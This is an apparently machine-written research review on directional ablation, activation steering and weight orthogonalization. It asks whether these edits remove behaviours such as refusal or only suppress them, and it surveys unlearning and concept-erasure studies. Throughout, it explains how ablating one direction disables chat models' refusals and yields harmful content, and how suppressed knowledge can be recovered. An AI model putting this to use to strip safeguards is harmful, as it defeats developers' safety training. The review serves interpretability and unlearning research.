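# Directional Ablation and Activation Steering: Do They Remove a Behaviour or Only Suppress It?

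## How a behaviour can be switched off by editing a direction

Directional ablation and activation steering are methods for changing what a language model does without retraining it. A language model takes in a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words), computes which token is likely to come next, and repeats this step until it has produced an answer. To make each prediction, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. For some behaviours, shifting or deleting one quantity in these activations is enough to switch the behaviour off. An engineer can make the change while the model runs, or write it permanently into the weights, the stored numbers that training produced. Switching a behaviour off this way does not show whether it is gone or could easily come back.

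Most of the research concerns a few behaviours. Refusal is a chat model's tendency to decline requests its developers consider harmful. Sycophancy is flattering the user, or agreeing with the user's opinions at the expense of accuracy. A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Refusal is the best measured of these behaviours and was the subject of the founding experiments.

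### The residual stream and the direction

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. At each token position, a transformer maintains a vector called the residual stream. The stream starts as the embedding, a vector that represents the token, and each layer adds its output to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing itself and is just the sum of the embedding and the outputs of earlier layers. Each layer reads the stream through a linear map, performs its own computation, and writes to the stream by multiplying the result by a matrix and adding the product. What a layer writes stays in the sum unless a later layer writes its negative.

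The residual stream is a vector with hundreds of entries in small models, and it can have tens of thousands in large ones. Such a vector is a point in a space with as many dimensions as it has entries. A direction in that space is given by a unit vector r, which has length one. The component of an activation h along r measures how far h extends in that direction. It equals the dot product r·h, which is calculated by multiplying the matching entries and adding the results. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, together with the matrices that act on it, without changing the model's behaviour. No single entry therefore has a privileged meaning, and a concept can lie along a direction that involves every entry a little.

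The linear representation hypothesis is the empirical claim that concepts often lie along directions, and it holds only approximately. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, mention the days of the week as an exception, because models represent them in a circle. Many other concepts fit a straight line well enough for the edits below to work.

The usual way to find a direction needs no training at all. *From Weights to Activations*, an overview of 2026, describes the general procedure: choose a concept, compute a vector for it, add the vector to the activations during generation. For the middle step researchers commonly take the difference-in-means vector,

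v = (average of h over prompts that evoke the behaviour) − (average of h over prompts that do not),

and divide it by its own length to get the direction r. Averaging cancels much of what varies within both sets of prompts, such as topic or phrasing. What remains is whatever differs between the two sets on the whole, and that can be more than the behaviour. Harmful requests differ from harmless ones in their subject matter as well as in the response they receive, so a vector computed from the two might track either. Only an intervention can show whether the vector has any influence on the output.

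### Three edits and a worked example

Activation steering adds a fixed multiple of a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + av.

A positive coefficient a pushes the activations towards the behaviour, and a negative one pushes them away. The shift is the same for every input.

Directional ablation measures the component along r and subtracts exactly that much:

h' = h − r(r·h).

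The amount it subtracts depends on the input, and the component afterwards is always zero.

Weight orthogonalization makes a permanent change. For a matrix W whose output goes into the residual stream, it substitutes

W' = W − rrᵀW.

The superscript T turns the column r into a row, so rᵀW gives the component of each column of W along r. Multiplying r by this row and subtracting the result from W removes those components. The new matrix's output therefore has no component along r, for any input.

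A two-dimensional example shows how ablation and steering differ. Let r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, and let the activation be h = (5, 1). Its component along r is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 3.8. Ablation subtracts 3.8 times r, which is (2.28, 3.04), and leaves (2.72, −2.04). Steering by −2r subtracts (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (3.8, −0.6), whose component along r is 1.8. A second activation, (2, −1), comes from an input that evokes the behaviour only faintly, and its component along r is 0.4.

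| | First state | Second state |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | (5, 1), component 3.8 | (2, −1), component 0.4 |
| After directional ablation | (2.72, −2.04), component 0 | (1.76, −1.32), component 0 |
| After steering by −2r | (3.8, −0.6), component 1.8 | (0.8, −2.6), component −1.6 |

Ablation gives both states the same component along r, which removes their difference in that direction. Steering lowers both components by 2, so the difference stays at 3.4. A fixed steering vector may therefore fail to suppress a strong instance of the behaviour while pushing the component of an innocuous input far below zero. Neither edit changes the parts of the states orthogonal to r, so the two ablated states are still different vectors.

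Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, observed this dependence on the input in practice. When they steered the chat model Llama 3 8B, the chance of a refusal at a given steering strength differed between harmful and harmless prompts. They also objected to ablation, on the ground that zero has no special claim to be the neutral value. Typical activations often lie far from the origin, and an ordinary, innocuous input may have a sizeable component along r. Their correction picks a reference activation h₀, the average over prompts without the behaviour, and restores its component after the ablation:

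h' = h − r(r·h) + r(r·h₀).

If the second state above were the reference, both states would end up with a component of 0.4. *SteeringSafety*, a 2025 benchmark, lists this variant, affine ablation, alongside the two simpler edits. In one RWKV model, a recurrent network rather than a transformer, plain ablation produced nonsense, while affine ablation produced readable text. Dang and Ngo (2026), in *Centered Ablation*, found that ablation at the last layer was similarly erratic across transformers; it had little effect on some and produced garbled text in one.

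### Why ablation can move into the weights

Directional ablation changes a model's activations while it runs, whereas weight orthogonalization changes its weights once, beforehand. The two are equivalent if the weight edit covers everything that writes to the residual stream.

Let P stand for the matrix I − rrᵀ, where I is the identity matrix. Multiplying an activation by P ablates it, since Ph = h − r(r·h). Each layer computes some internal vector z and writes Wz + b, where W is its output matrix and b its bias, a constant vector that the layer adds regardless of the input. After n layers the stream is

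h = e + (W₁z₁ + b₁) + … + (Wₙzₙ + bₙ),

with e for the embedding. Multiplication by P distributes over a sum, so

Ph = Pe + (PW₁z₁ + Pb₁) + … + (PWₙzₙ + Pbₙ).

Ablating the total therefore gives the same vector as ablating each contribution before the model adds it. PW₁ is the orthogonalized matrix, W₁ − rrᵀW₁. Glass and colleagues derive the equivalence for a single matrix from the fact that both steps are linear, so one can carry out the projection in advance without adding computation at run time.

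The internal vectors z depend on what earlier layers have written, so it remains to show that they are the same in both versions. At every token position, the first layer receives the same input, Pe, in both versions, so it computes the same z₁. It also contributes the same output, PW₁z₁ + Pb₁, because the run-time intervention removes the component along r from what the layer has written, while the edited matrix and bias cannot produce one. The second layer then receives the same input in both versions, and the argument repeats for each layer up to the final prediction. Apart from rounding, the two models therefore respond identically to every prompt.

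The equivalence holds only if the edit covers the embedding, every output matrix and every bias, because a single unedited bias with a component along r would put that component back at every position. There must also be no non-linear step between each matrix and the addition, since such a step could reintroduce a component along r. The equivalence applies to ablation throughout the model. Ablation after only one layer is a weaker edit, because later layers can still add a component along r.

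Unlike ablation, steering by a constant offset can't be built into a weight matrix. No change to W can make it add −2r on every input, because Wz is zero whenever z is zero. Glass and colleagues therefore state that constant steering does not fold into the weights. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead treats a steering vector as a change to the model's parameters, since it changes the bias from b to b + av. The two accounts agree if "weights" means only matrices in the first and includes biases in the second. Elhage and colleagues connect them by showing that a matrix can absorb a bias if one entry of its input always equals one. Steering can therefore also be made permanent by changing one bias at one layer, after which the running sum carries the offset to later layers. This still shifts every input equally, and the matrices can still write along r as before.

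### The refusal experiments

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues made directional ablation widely known with *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (NeurIPS 2024), a study of 13 openly available chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In an April 2024 preview, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, they recount that they first tried to trace refusal to individual components, such as particular attention heads, but found only the rough outline of a mechanism. They then looked for a higher-level explanation, asking whether many different harmful requests all lead to one intermediate feature, a bottleneck, from which refusal follows.

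If refusals pass through such a bottleneck, erasing the feature should block them, and inserting it should produce refusals even in response to harmless instructions. For each model, the researchers computed difference-in-means vectors from harmful and harmless instructions, selected one direction, and used it to test both predictions.

In the first test, the researchers ablated the direction throughout the model and gave it harmful instructions (100, according to the preview) from a public benchmark covering ten categories of harm. They scored refusals by counting answers that contained stock refusal phrases. Refusals fell sharply across model families and sizes. A low score does not by itself show that a model complied, since an incoherent answer would also lack those phrases. The researchers therefore had a second model classify each answer as safe or unsafe, and this also showed that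 the edited models produced more harmful content.

For the second test, they added the vector to the activations on harmless instructions, and the models began to refuse those. In one example from the preview, Gemma 7B declined to name five books on machine learning because doing so "would be unethical and potentially harmful". This test is in some respects the more informative of the two, because ablation could conceivably stop refusals by damaging something that refusal depends on. Damage would be unlikely to produce fluent refusals, with invented reasons, of requests that the model normally fulfils. In the preview's version of the procedure, the researchers also chose each direction only for its ability to block refusal, not to cause it.

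The preview acknowledges that parts of this were not new. Researchers had long extracted concept directions from contrasting prompts. In 2023, Zou and colleagues showed that adding a harmfulness direction raised refusals of harmless prompts by 8 percentage points in one model. Rimsky and colleagues, also in 2023, steered a model's multiple-choice answers towards and away from refusal, but found that the method did not overcome refusals in free text. The new contributions were blocking refusal in free text in many models, using one direction for each, and making the edit permanent.

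Glass and colleagues have since reproduced the effect of that permanent version by orthogonalizing the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They applied the full edit to the three Llama models and a tuned fraction of it to the other two. They had a language model judge the answers to 100 harmful prompts instead of counting refusal phrases. The mean refusal rate dropped from 90 to 6 per cent. In Llama-3 8B it dropped from 98 to 4 per cent, but Qwen3-14B still refused 12 per cent of the prompts.

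### What "mediated by a single direction" claims

"Mediated" is a causal term, meaning that a harmful request influences the decision to refuse through the component along r. Setting this component to zero therefore blocks the influence, and raising it has the same effect as a harmful request. The two tests support this causal claim for the models and prompts tested. Each model has its own direction, and the team left open whether larger models, or models with different safety training, would follow the same pattern.

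The claim leaves mostly open what the direction represents. The preview uses "refusal direction" as a convenient label for a vector that may represent harm, danger, or nothing a person could name. A direction for "this request is dangerous" would pass both tests as long as the model refuses whatever it represents as dangerous. Editing the direction intervenes at one point in a longer process, and the result doesn't explain how the model computes the component from the text of a request or how later layers turn it into a written refusal.

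The experiments show that one direction suffices to block most refusals, but not that it is the only direction that would. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), whom Dang and Ngo cite, later found whole cones of refusal directions. The preview gives further evidence for a one-dimensional account. From the middle layers onwards, the direction along which the activations vary most separates harmful from harmless prompts by itself, and in later layers it coincides with the difference in means. However, this finding only describes how two sets of prompts differ. Refusal could also depend on smaller differences, which a plot of the largest one would not reveal.

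Lastly, an edit along one direction is small compared with the model. It removes one of the residual stream's thousands of dimensions and leaves nearly all of what the model learned in training, including whatever computes that a request is harmful. Glass and colleagues also found that refusals returned in their edited models after ordinary further training, even though that training had reversed almost none of the edit.

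## What would count as removing a behaviour rather than suppressing it

An edit can remain in a model after its intended effect has disappeared, as happened in Glass and colleagues' retrained models. We therefore need to define the removal of a behaviour separately from the persistence of the edit.

Suppression and excision are the two ends of a scale. A behaviour that has stopped is suppressed if the model keeps parts that would let it return easily, and excised if those parts are gone. Both terms apply only if the rest of the model still works, since a model that produces only garbled text has lost every behaviour.

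With enough training, developers can teach a language model almost any behaviour, so showing that a behaviour can return is weak evidence that it was only suppressed. How easily it returns should be compared with how easily a model of similar size and ability that never had the behaviour can learn it. Let C be the amount of training needed to bring the behaviour back in the edited model, measured for example in training examples, and let C₀ be the amount needed to teach it to the comparison model. A ratio C/C₀ near 0 means suppression and a ratio near 1 means excision, with no exact threshold between them. If the comparison model needed 1,000 examples, the ratio would be 0.01 for an edited model that needed 10 and 0.9 for one that needed 900.

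C is the least effort needed to restore the behaviour, and nobody can be sure of having found the easiest method. One easy method is enough to show that the behaviour was only suppressed, so a claim that it was removed depends on every attempt so far having failed to find one.

Research on unlearning, the attempt to make a trained model lose specified knowledge, often draws a similar distinction based on a method's aim. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) reserves "removal" for methods that aim to eliminate the influence of particular training data on the parameters, and uses "suppression" for methods that target outputs. *SoK* (2025), a survey of the field, also classifies methods by intention, and counts interventions on hidden states as suppression. Weight orthogonalization is hard to classify this way because it changes parameters in order to change an output. A method's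 aim also doesn't show what the method achieved.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, define removal by its result. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Unlearning has removed this fact if the final weights would have been no different, apart from chance variation in training, had the true year been 1949. In symbols,

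I(U(θ), Y) = 0,

where Y is the answer, θ the trained weights, U(θ) the weights after unlearning, and I the mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. This is stricter than excision because it ignores cost. Weights from which only an absurdly expensive computation could extract the year would still violate it.

### Five tests

Several kinds of experiment help show where an edit falls on the scale from suppression to removal. A model passes a test if the behaviour, or the information behind it, does not appear.

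The simplest test is the withdrawal test, which involves undoing the edit and running the model again. If the only change was a run-time edit, the behaviour will return, because the weights never changed and undoing the edit restores the original model exactly. The test becomes informative if something else has changed, for instance if developers trained the model further with a steering vector in place. If the behaviour then stays away after the vector is removed, the rest of the model no longer produces it even with the original mechanism available again. The model might still produce it through another mechanism, or relearn it quickly.

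In the reading test, researchers train a classifier, called a probe, to predict from the edited model's activations whether the original model would have shown the behaviour. The edit passes if the probe can't do this, but a more powerful classifier might still succeed. The weights can also hold information that a probe can't detect in the activations. Deeb and Roger give the example of RMU, an unlearning method that perturbs a model's activations on harmful topics. Probes do badly on models treated with it, yet jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safeguards, can still extract the knowledge. A failure is also inconclusive, because a model may carry information that doesn't affect its output.

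In the evocation test, researchers add other vectors to the edited model's activations and check whether the behaviour appears. Jang (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, applied this test to image classifiers that had supposedly unlearned a class of images. Jang used sparse autoencoders, which decompose activations into many rarely active features, to find features specific to that class, and then steered with them. This restored much of the lost recognition for most of the 12 unlearning methods examined. A failure to evoke the behaviour tells us only about the directions tried, in a space that may have thousands of dimensions. If the behaviour does appear, the experimenter still needs a control, because optimizing a vector until the behaviour appears in effect trains a single bias, and this might produce the behaviour even in a model that never had it.

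The input test uses paraphrases, other languages, longer conversations or altered triggers. Passing it shows that the edit works beyond the prompts that produced the vector, but the behaviour could still appear on inputs nobody has tried. For example, RMU withstood many automated attacks but failed against human-written jailbreaks.

The relearning test comes closest to the definition because it estimates C and C₀ directly. It involves training the edited model on examples of the behaviour, giving the same training to a model that never had the behaviour, and comparing how fast they learn. If the edited model learns no faster, that is evidence of excision, but only for the training recipes tried. The test could also miss an easier way to restore the behaviour, perhaps one that needs no training.

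### What linear erasure guarantees

The reading test has the most developed theory because researchers studying gender bias in word embeddings, which assign one fixed vector to each word, encountered the problem years before anyone ablated refusal. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues computed a gender direction from pairs such as "he" and "she" and set the component along that direction to zero in the vectors of gender-neutral words, which is the same operation as directional ablation.

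Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, examined the edited vectors of the 1,000 words that were most biased before the edit. Sorting them into two clusters without labels reproduced the original male and female groups with 92.5 per cent accuracy, compared with 99.9 per cent before the edit. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 edited words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others with 88.9 per cent accuracy. The edit moved words relative to the gender direction but left most of them near their old neighbours, so "nurse" was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Gonen and Goldberg concluded that the direction measures a word's gender association but doesn't determine it, and that the method mostly hid the bias.

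One response is to remove more directions. *Null It Out* (Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues, 2020) proposed iterative nullspace projection, which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects the vectors so that this classifier can no longer predict it, and repeats the process with a new classifier trained on the projected vectors. After the removal of ten directions learned this way, linear classifiers correctly identified a word's gender bias 54.4 per cent of the time, compared with 80.7 per cent after the removal of ten hand-picked directions.

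After 35 rounds, a linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100 to 49.3 per cent. A small neural network could still recover gender from the same vectors with 85.0 per cent accuracy. The type of nonlinear classifier that Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance, so anyone using only that classifier would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

Repeated projection also removes much that has nothing to do with the concept. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues, 2022) found that a single projection, along the difference between the class means, protected about as well against linear classifiers as repeated projection did. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) explains why. It calls a concept linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it from the activations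 with a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including cross-entropy, the usual measure of error in training classifiers. The paper proves that this holds if and only if the average activation is the same for every class.

If all classes have the same average activation, no linear classifier can do better than the best constant guess. A linear classifier's average output for a class equals its output at that class's average activation. Because the loss is convex, replacing the varying outputs within a class with their average cannot increase the expected loss. When all classes share one average activation, this replacement gives the same constant for every input, so that constant does at least as well as the classifier. Conversely, when the averages differ, some linear classifier can use the difference to do better than any constant guess.

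LEACE makes the average activation the same for every class of a concept while changing the activations as little as possible. It rescales the space so that the activations vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and reverses the rescaling. To erase 18 parts of speech from the language model BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, whereas iterative projection removed 360 and still left the concept partly readable.

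The theorem applies to directional ablation too. Let μ₁ be the average activation on prompts that evoke the behaviour, μ₀ the average on the others, and P = I − rrᵀ the ablation. If r points along the difference-in-means vector v = μ₁ − μ₀, then

Pμ₁ − Pμ₀ = Pv = 0.

A single ablation counts as removal in an exact but narrow sense. It makes the averages equal at the layer and token position that supplied v, so no linear classifier trained there on the same prompts can do better than a constant guess.

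The first difficulty is that a nonlinear classifier may still detect the behaviour after an erasure. Suppose the behaviour then corresponds to activations of −1 and +1 in equal numbers, and its absence to an activation of 0. Both averages are 0, so a linear classifier trained with cross-entropy learns nothing, but squaring the activation separates the two cases perfectly. Even the linear rule "above 0.5 means the behaviour" gets three quarters of the cases right if both are equally common, because the guarantee concerns convex losses and the number of errors is not a convex loss. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can protect against every nonlinear classifier without destroying other information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a method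 aimed at nonlinear classifiers and measures how much useful information it loses. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) describes earlier nonlinear methods as giving only limited guarantees of complete erasure.

The guarantee also applies only to the data used to compute the averages, taken as a whole. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to numerical representations of chest X-rays to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. Classifiers could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis. For refusal, the equivalent would be a signal that can't be detected across all prompts together but can still be detected among requests on a single topic.

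A third problem is that later layers of a deep network can compute the concept again. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT by iterative projection and then trained probes on the layers above. The probes lost only about 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy when the erasure was in any of the first seven layers, but between 17 and 46 points when it was higher up. After an early erasure, the later layers presumably rebuilt the part of speech from information the projection had left intact, such as the word's identity.

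Belrose and colleagues erase a concept at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasures have altered. Erasers fitted separately to the original model could miss the concept, because each edit changes what the following layers compute. Directional ablation of refusal also removes a component at every layer, but it uses the same direction r throughout, and the difference in means at another layer may point in a different direction. Marshall and colleagues had imperfect control over refusal and wondered whether ablation leaves some information about it behind. In preliminary experiments, however, LEACE did not improve their control and often made it worse.

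### The relearning test in practice

Retraining a model on examples of a lost behaviour may teach it the behaviour afresh. Deeb and Roger avoided this problem by using facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of twentieth-century events. They divided the facts into five sets of 157, made the chat model Llama 3 8B unlearn all of them, retrained it on four sets and tested it on the fifth. Any recovery on the fifth set must therefore draw on information still in the weights.

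Deeb and Roger compared three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which increases the model's error on the target facts while keeping it low on other text. When unlearning had reduced the model's accuracy on other material by at most 5 per cent, the retrained models reached at least 88 per cent of the accuracy the original model reached after the same retraining. As a control, they retrained a model that had never seen their invented list of names and birth years. It got at most 31.2 per cent of the held-out birth years right, compared with the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options.

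They also built a model in which they knew the information was only hidden. They trained only the first half of its layers on the invented birthdays, until it answered 98 per cent correctly, then froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35 per cent, although the layers that had learned the birthdays were unchanged. Retraining on other birthdays quickly raised accuracy to 83 per cent.

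Neither the 88 per cent figure nor the experimental design applies directly to refusal. The figure concerns knowledge from pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from general text. When the model learned the birthdays in fine-tuning, a shorter, later phase, two of the methods kept recovery below 35 per cent, though RMU did not. Developers usually train models to refuse in such a later phase. The design relies on facts that are independent of one another, and refusals are not independent. Training a model to refuse some harmful requests teaches it to refuse others, even if it has never refused anything before. Deeb and Roger concede the same limit for skills such as coding.

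To show that a behaviour has been removed, then, we have to compare the model with one that never learned it. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) made such a comparison in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained a small model with 100 million parameters on English and Korean text, and an otherwise identical model on the English text only. They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs matched those of the English-only model almost perfectly in both languages. They also trained a third model, from random weights, to imitate the English-only model's outputs.

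All three models now behaved alike. But over 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned the language much faster than the English-only model, while the third learned it about as slowly as the English-only model. The same pattern appeared in models that had supposedly lost the ability to multiply and divide. This is the clearest evidence that testing outputs alone, however thoroughly, cannot show that a behaviour has been removed.

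Later work has mostly confirmed that ordinary unlearning only suppresses knowledge, and has exposed several ways to misread the retraining test. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports the results of retraining 11 versions of Llama 3.1 8B that had been trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge. The RMU version regained 27 percentage points of accuracy. Some others regained little, but only because unlearning had broken the models altogether.

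In *Distance Is Not Enough* (2026), the outcome depended on the optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. No model recovered anything with one common optimizer, and another ruined every model, so neither could be used to tell hidden knowledge from absent knowledge. *Unlearning by Extrapolating a Shrink-and-Heal Lookahead* (2026) retrains each model and measures its distance, on a scale from 0 to 1, from a model that never saw the data and received the same retraining. A model that had undergone no unlearning ended 0.214 away, and the closest of five unlearning methods ended 0.019 away. The smaller distance suggests near-complete removal but may overstate it, because the facts concern fictitious authors and are learned by fine-tuning, and Deeb and Roger warn that such facts make unlearning look more robust than it is.

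Some methods make forgotten knowledge harder to restore. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that retraining its unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts brought back little beyond those facts. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses Deeb and Roger's procedure to compare models that had forgotten equally well, and finds less recovery when its own technique is added. Lee and colleagues partly randomize an unlearned model's weights, then train it to imitate the outputs it gave before randomization. At the strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one trained from scratch on filtered data.

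### Why an edit to the weights is not enough

A steering hook is code that adds a vector whenever the model runs. If its operator never switches it off, users never see the behaviour, but the hook still only suppresses it, because every part that produced the behaviour remains and the operator can restore it by deleting the hook. *Position* (2026), which criticizes loose use of the term "unlearning", similarly describes run-time interventions as controls around an unchanged model. How much this matters depends on who wants the behaviour back. A user who can only send prompts cannot remove the hook, so the input test is the relevant one for that user.

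A weight edit looks more final, and one might argue as follows:

1. A model's behaviour on a given input comes from its weights.
2. Weight orthogonalization changes the weights permanently.
3. The edited model no longer shows the behaviour.
4. If a permanent change to the weights stops a behaviour, the parts that would let it return cheaply are gone.
5. Therefore the behaviour is gone, in the sense of excision.

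The first two premises are true if we ignore the random choice of words during generation. The third is an empirical claim that holds approximately for refusal. The fourth is false. Deeb and Roger's model with the frozen layers is a counterexample, because unlearning permanently changed its weights but left the birthdays in the layers below.

The two forms of ablation are equivalent, which leads to the same conclusion. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) distinguishes them only by who could apply or undo them. The orthogonalized checkpoint has the same activations as a model with a hook that ablates r, so if the hook leaves the computation of "this request is harmful" intact, the checkpoint does too. Premise 4 seems plausible because "in the weights" can mean either that an edit lasts or that it reaches everything relevant, but orthogonalization ensures only that it lasts.

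If the owner has deleted the original checkpoint and no other copy exists, the row rᵀW that the edit discarded from each output matrix W is lost. Nobody can calculate it from the edited matrix W' alone, because many different originals would give the same W'. The loss is small, however, at one dimension out of thousands. The matrices through which later layers read the stream are unchanged, so a component along r would affect them as before, whatever its source. Marshall and colleagues note that in the original experiments, adding the vector back after an ablation brought refusals back.

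A constant vector would make the model refuse harmless requests too. To restore selective refusal, training would have to reconnect the detection of harm with r or another direction. Deleting the original checkpoint therefore rules out one very easy way to restore the behaviour and raises C by an unknown amount. Only evocation and relearning tests on the edited checkpoint can show how far it has moved along the scale.

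### Knowledge of the behaviour and general ability

A model whose refusal behaviour has been excised can still define refusal, recognize one in a transcript, and write one for a character in a story. A model trained on general text without any safety training can do the same, because that text includes descriptions of people declining requests. Knowledge that the comparison model shares lowers both C and C₀ and leaves their ratio unchanged. The behaviour therefore needs to be defined precisely before testing begins. For example, a model can lose the behaviour "declines harmful requests without instructions to do so" and still write a refusal when asked.

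This case also shows why the reading test alone cannot tell removal from suppression. A probe may succeed because the model represents the concept of refusal, or of harm, without acting on it. Elazar and colleagues found no correlation between how accurately a probe could read a linguistic property from BERT and how much removing that property hurt the model's predictions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end even improved its predictions slightly.

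General ability can cause the opposite error, in which removal is mistaken for suppression. A very capable model might learn to refuse from a few dozen examples even if it had never refused before. If an edited model learns to refuse from equally few, its speed is not evidence that the edit left anything behind. The number of examples is therefore meaningful only when compared with C₀ from a model of comparable ability.

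Such a model is often hard to obtain, because retraining a large model from scratch without any trace of a behaviour costs too much for most researchers. Model organisms, which researchers deliberately train to have an unwanted behaviour, avoid this problem because the version saved just before that training provides an exact comparison. But their behaviour comes from fine-tuning, so edits may remove it more easily than a more deeply ingrained one. For refusal in a released chat model, the nearest substitute is the base model it was trained from. The two differ in much besides refusal, so the base model can give only a rough value for C₀.

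## What the edit leaves in the model, and what happens when it is withdrawn

A model refuses in at least three steps. Some layers detect that the request is harmful (recognition), the model writes a large component along the direction r into the residual stream (signal), and later layers turn that component into the words of a refusal (expression). Other behaviours divide in the same way. For a backdoor, the steps would be detecting the trigger, signalling its presence, and producing the unwanted output.

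Each step is a function that many parts of the network can perform together. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, measured which attention heads in the chat model OLMo-3 7B write the refusal decision at the end of the prompt. The most influential head accounted for 11.7 per cent of the heads' refusal-specific effect, and it took 67 heads to reach 80 per cent.

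All three edits act on the signal. Activation steering at one layer adds a constant to it. Earlier layers process a given text exactly as before, while later layers keep their weights but receive the shifted signal. Directional ablation sets the signal to zero at every layer and token position. It changes no weights, but the layers that recognise harm now receive activations with no component along r, so recognition is unaffected only if it did not use that component. Weight orthogonalization has the same effect on the activations. It changes matrices throughout the model, including those in layers that recognise harm or word the answer, but each layer loses only its ability to write along r.

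### Withdrawing a run-time edit

A run-time edit on its own always fails the withdrawal test because it never changes the model's weights. The weights determine the probability of every possible next token for a given text, so once the operator removes the hook, a new conversation gets exactly the probabilities that the original model would have given, however long the hook was active.

This argument holds only for a fresh input, because a language model's own answers become part of the text from which it predicts the next token. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request under ablation, and the operator then removes the hook and lets the conversation continue. The weights and the computation are the original ones, but the text now includes the compliant answer, just as if somebody had typed it in. The software also commonly stores intermediate results for earlier tokens to avoid computing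 them twice. Results stored while the hook was active carry the effects of the edit until the software discards them.

Text already in the conversation can change whether a model refuses. Reblitz-Richardson tested this in GPT-OSS-20B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, by inserting text into that reasoning. Text that cast the request as harmful made the model refuse all 7 harmless requests tried. Text that excused the request made it comply with 6 of 10 requests that it otherwise refused, and with 5 of the same 10 when the test was repeated. These are small samples from one model, and a person wrote the inserted text for the test. The experiment did not measure how strongly an answer produced under ablation would affect later refusals.

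### What a weight edit discards

An owner who has kept the discarded row rᵀW for each edited matrix can undo weight orthogonalization exactly, because W = W' + r(rᵀW). W' alone is not enough, because different matrices can produce the same W'. For example, if r is again (0.6, 0.8) and W has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 1), then rᵀW = (3, 2) and W' has the rows (−0.8, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.6). A matrix with the rows (−0.8, 3.8) and (0.6, 3.4) has rᵀW = (0, 5), but the edit turns it into the same W'.

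Someone who has only the edited weights can work out which direction the edit removed, but not what each layer used to write along it. Both columns of W' are orthogonal to r, and in two dimensions only r and its negative have that property. The same holds in a real model for any output matrix whose original columns spanned the whole space.

The missing row, rᵀW, lists how strongly each entry of a layer's internal vector z raises or lowers the signal, because (rᵀW)z is the amount that the layer's matrix W adds to the signal. Discarding the row cuts the link from recognition to signal in every layer. The edit does not change the matrices that read the stream, including the final one, which converts the stream into token probabilities.

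### Expression: adding the vector back

If the later layers still work, restoring the signal should restore refusals. Marshall and colleagues credit Arditi and colleagues with showing this, but Arditi and colleagues' main test of inducing refusal added the vector to unedited models. Marshall and colleagues' own experiments are therefore more direct evidence.

Marshall and colleagues replaced the component along r at one layer with a chosen value, where 0 was the average on harmless prompts and 1 the average on harmful ones. Llama 3 8B complied with a harmful request when the value was 0, and refused to list things to consider before changing careers when it was 1. The edit applied to the whole stream at that layer, so the original component could not bypass it. The later layers must therefore have responded to the value they received, wherever it came from.

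The team tested this on ten models, using a larger model to judge whether each answer was a refusal. Values slightly below 0 and slightly above 1 worked best in Llama 3 8B, and in some models none of the steering methods tried gave full control. In these experiments, the later layers could still write along r and so strengthen the restored signal. They cannot do this in a fully orthogonalized checkpoint, which might therefore need a larger push to refuse as readily. The experiments are still good evidence that the layers that read the signal survive.

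Zero on the original scale also doesn't necessarily mean "no refusal". Reblitz-Richardson set the component to zero at a single layer of OLMo-3 and compared the model's responses to 100 harmful requests before and after. The model stopped refusing 17 requests and started refusing 33 others. Edits of matching size along five random directions changed no decisions. The new refusals may occur because ablation raises a component that was below zero, which can move an activation towards refusal.

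### Recognition: does the model still register harm?

Ablation could stop refusals by making the model treat harmful requests as harmless, or it could leave the model able to recognise harm but stop that recognition from leading to a refusal. Some researchers had assumed the first. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examines whether recognising harm is distinct from refusing in three chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

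Chat software wraps each request in marker tokens, some of which follow the user's text. Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker. The informative cases were harmful requests that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, such as a question about "strangling" options, a term from finance. At the last token of the request, activations in these cases mostly resembled those for other requests of the same harmfulness, but at the last marker they resembled those for requests that had received the same response.

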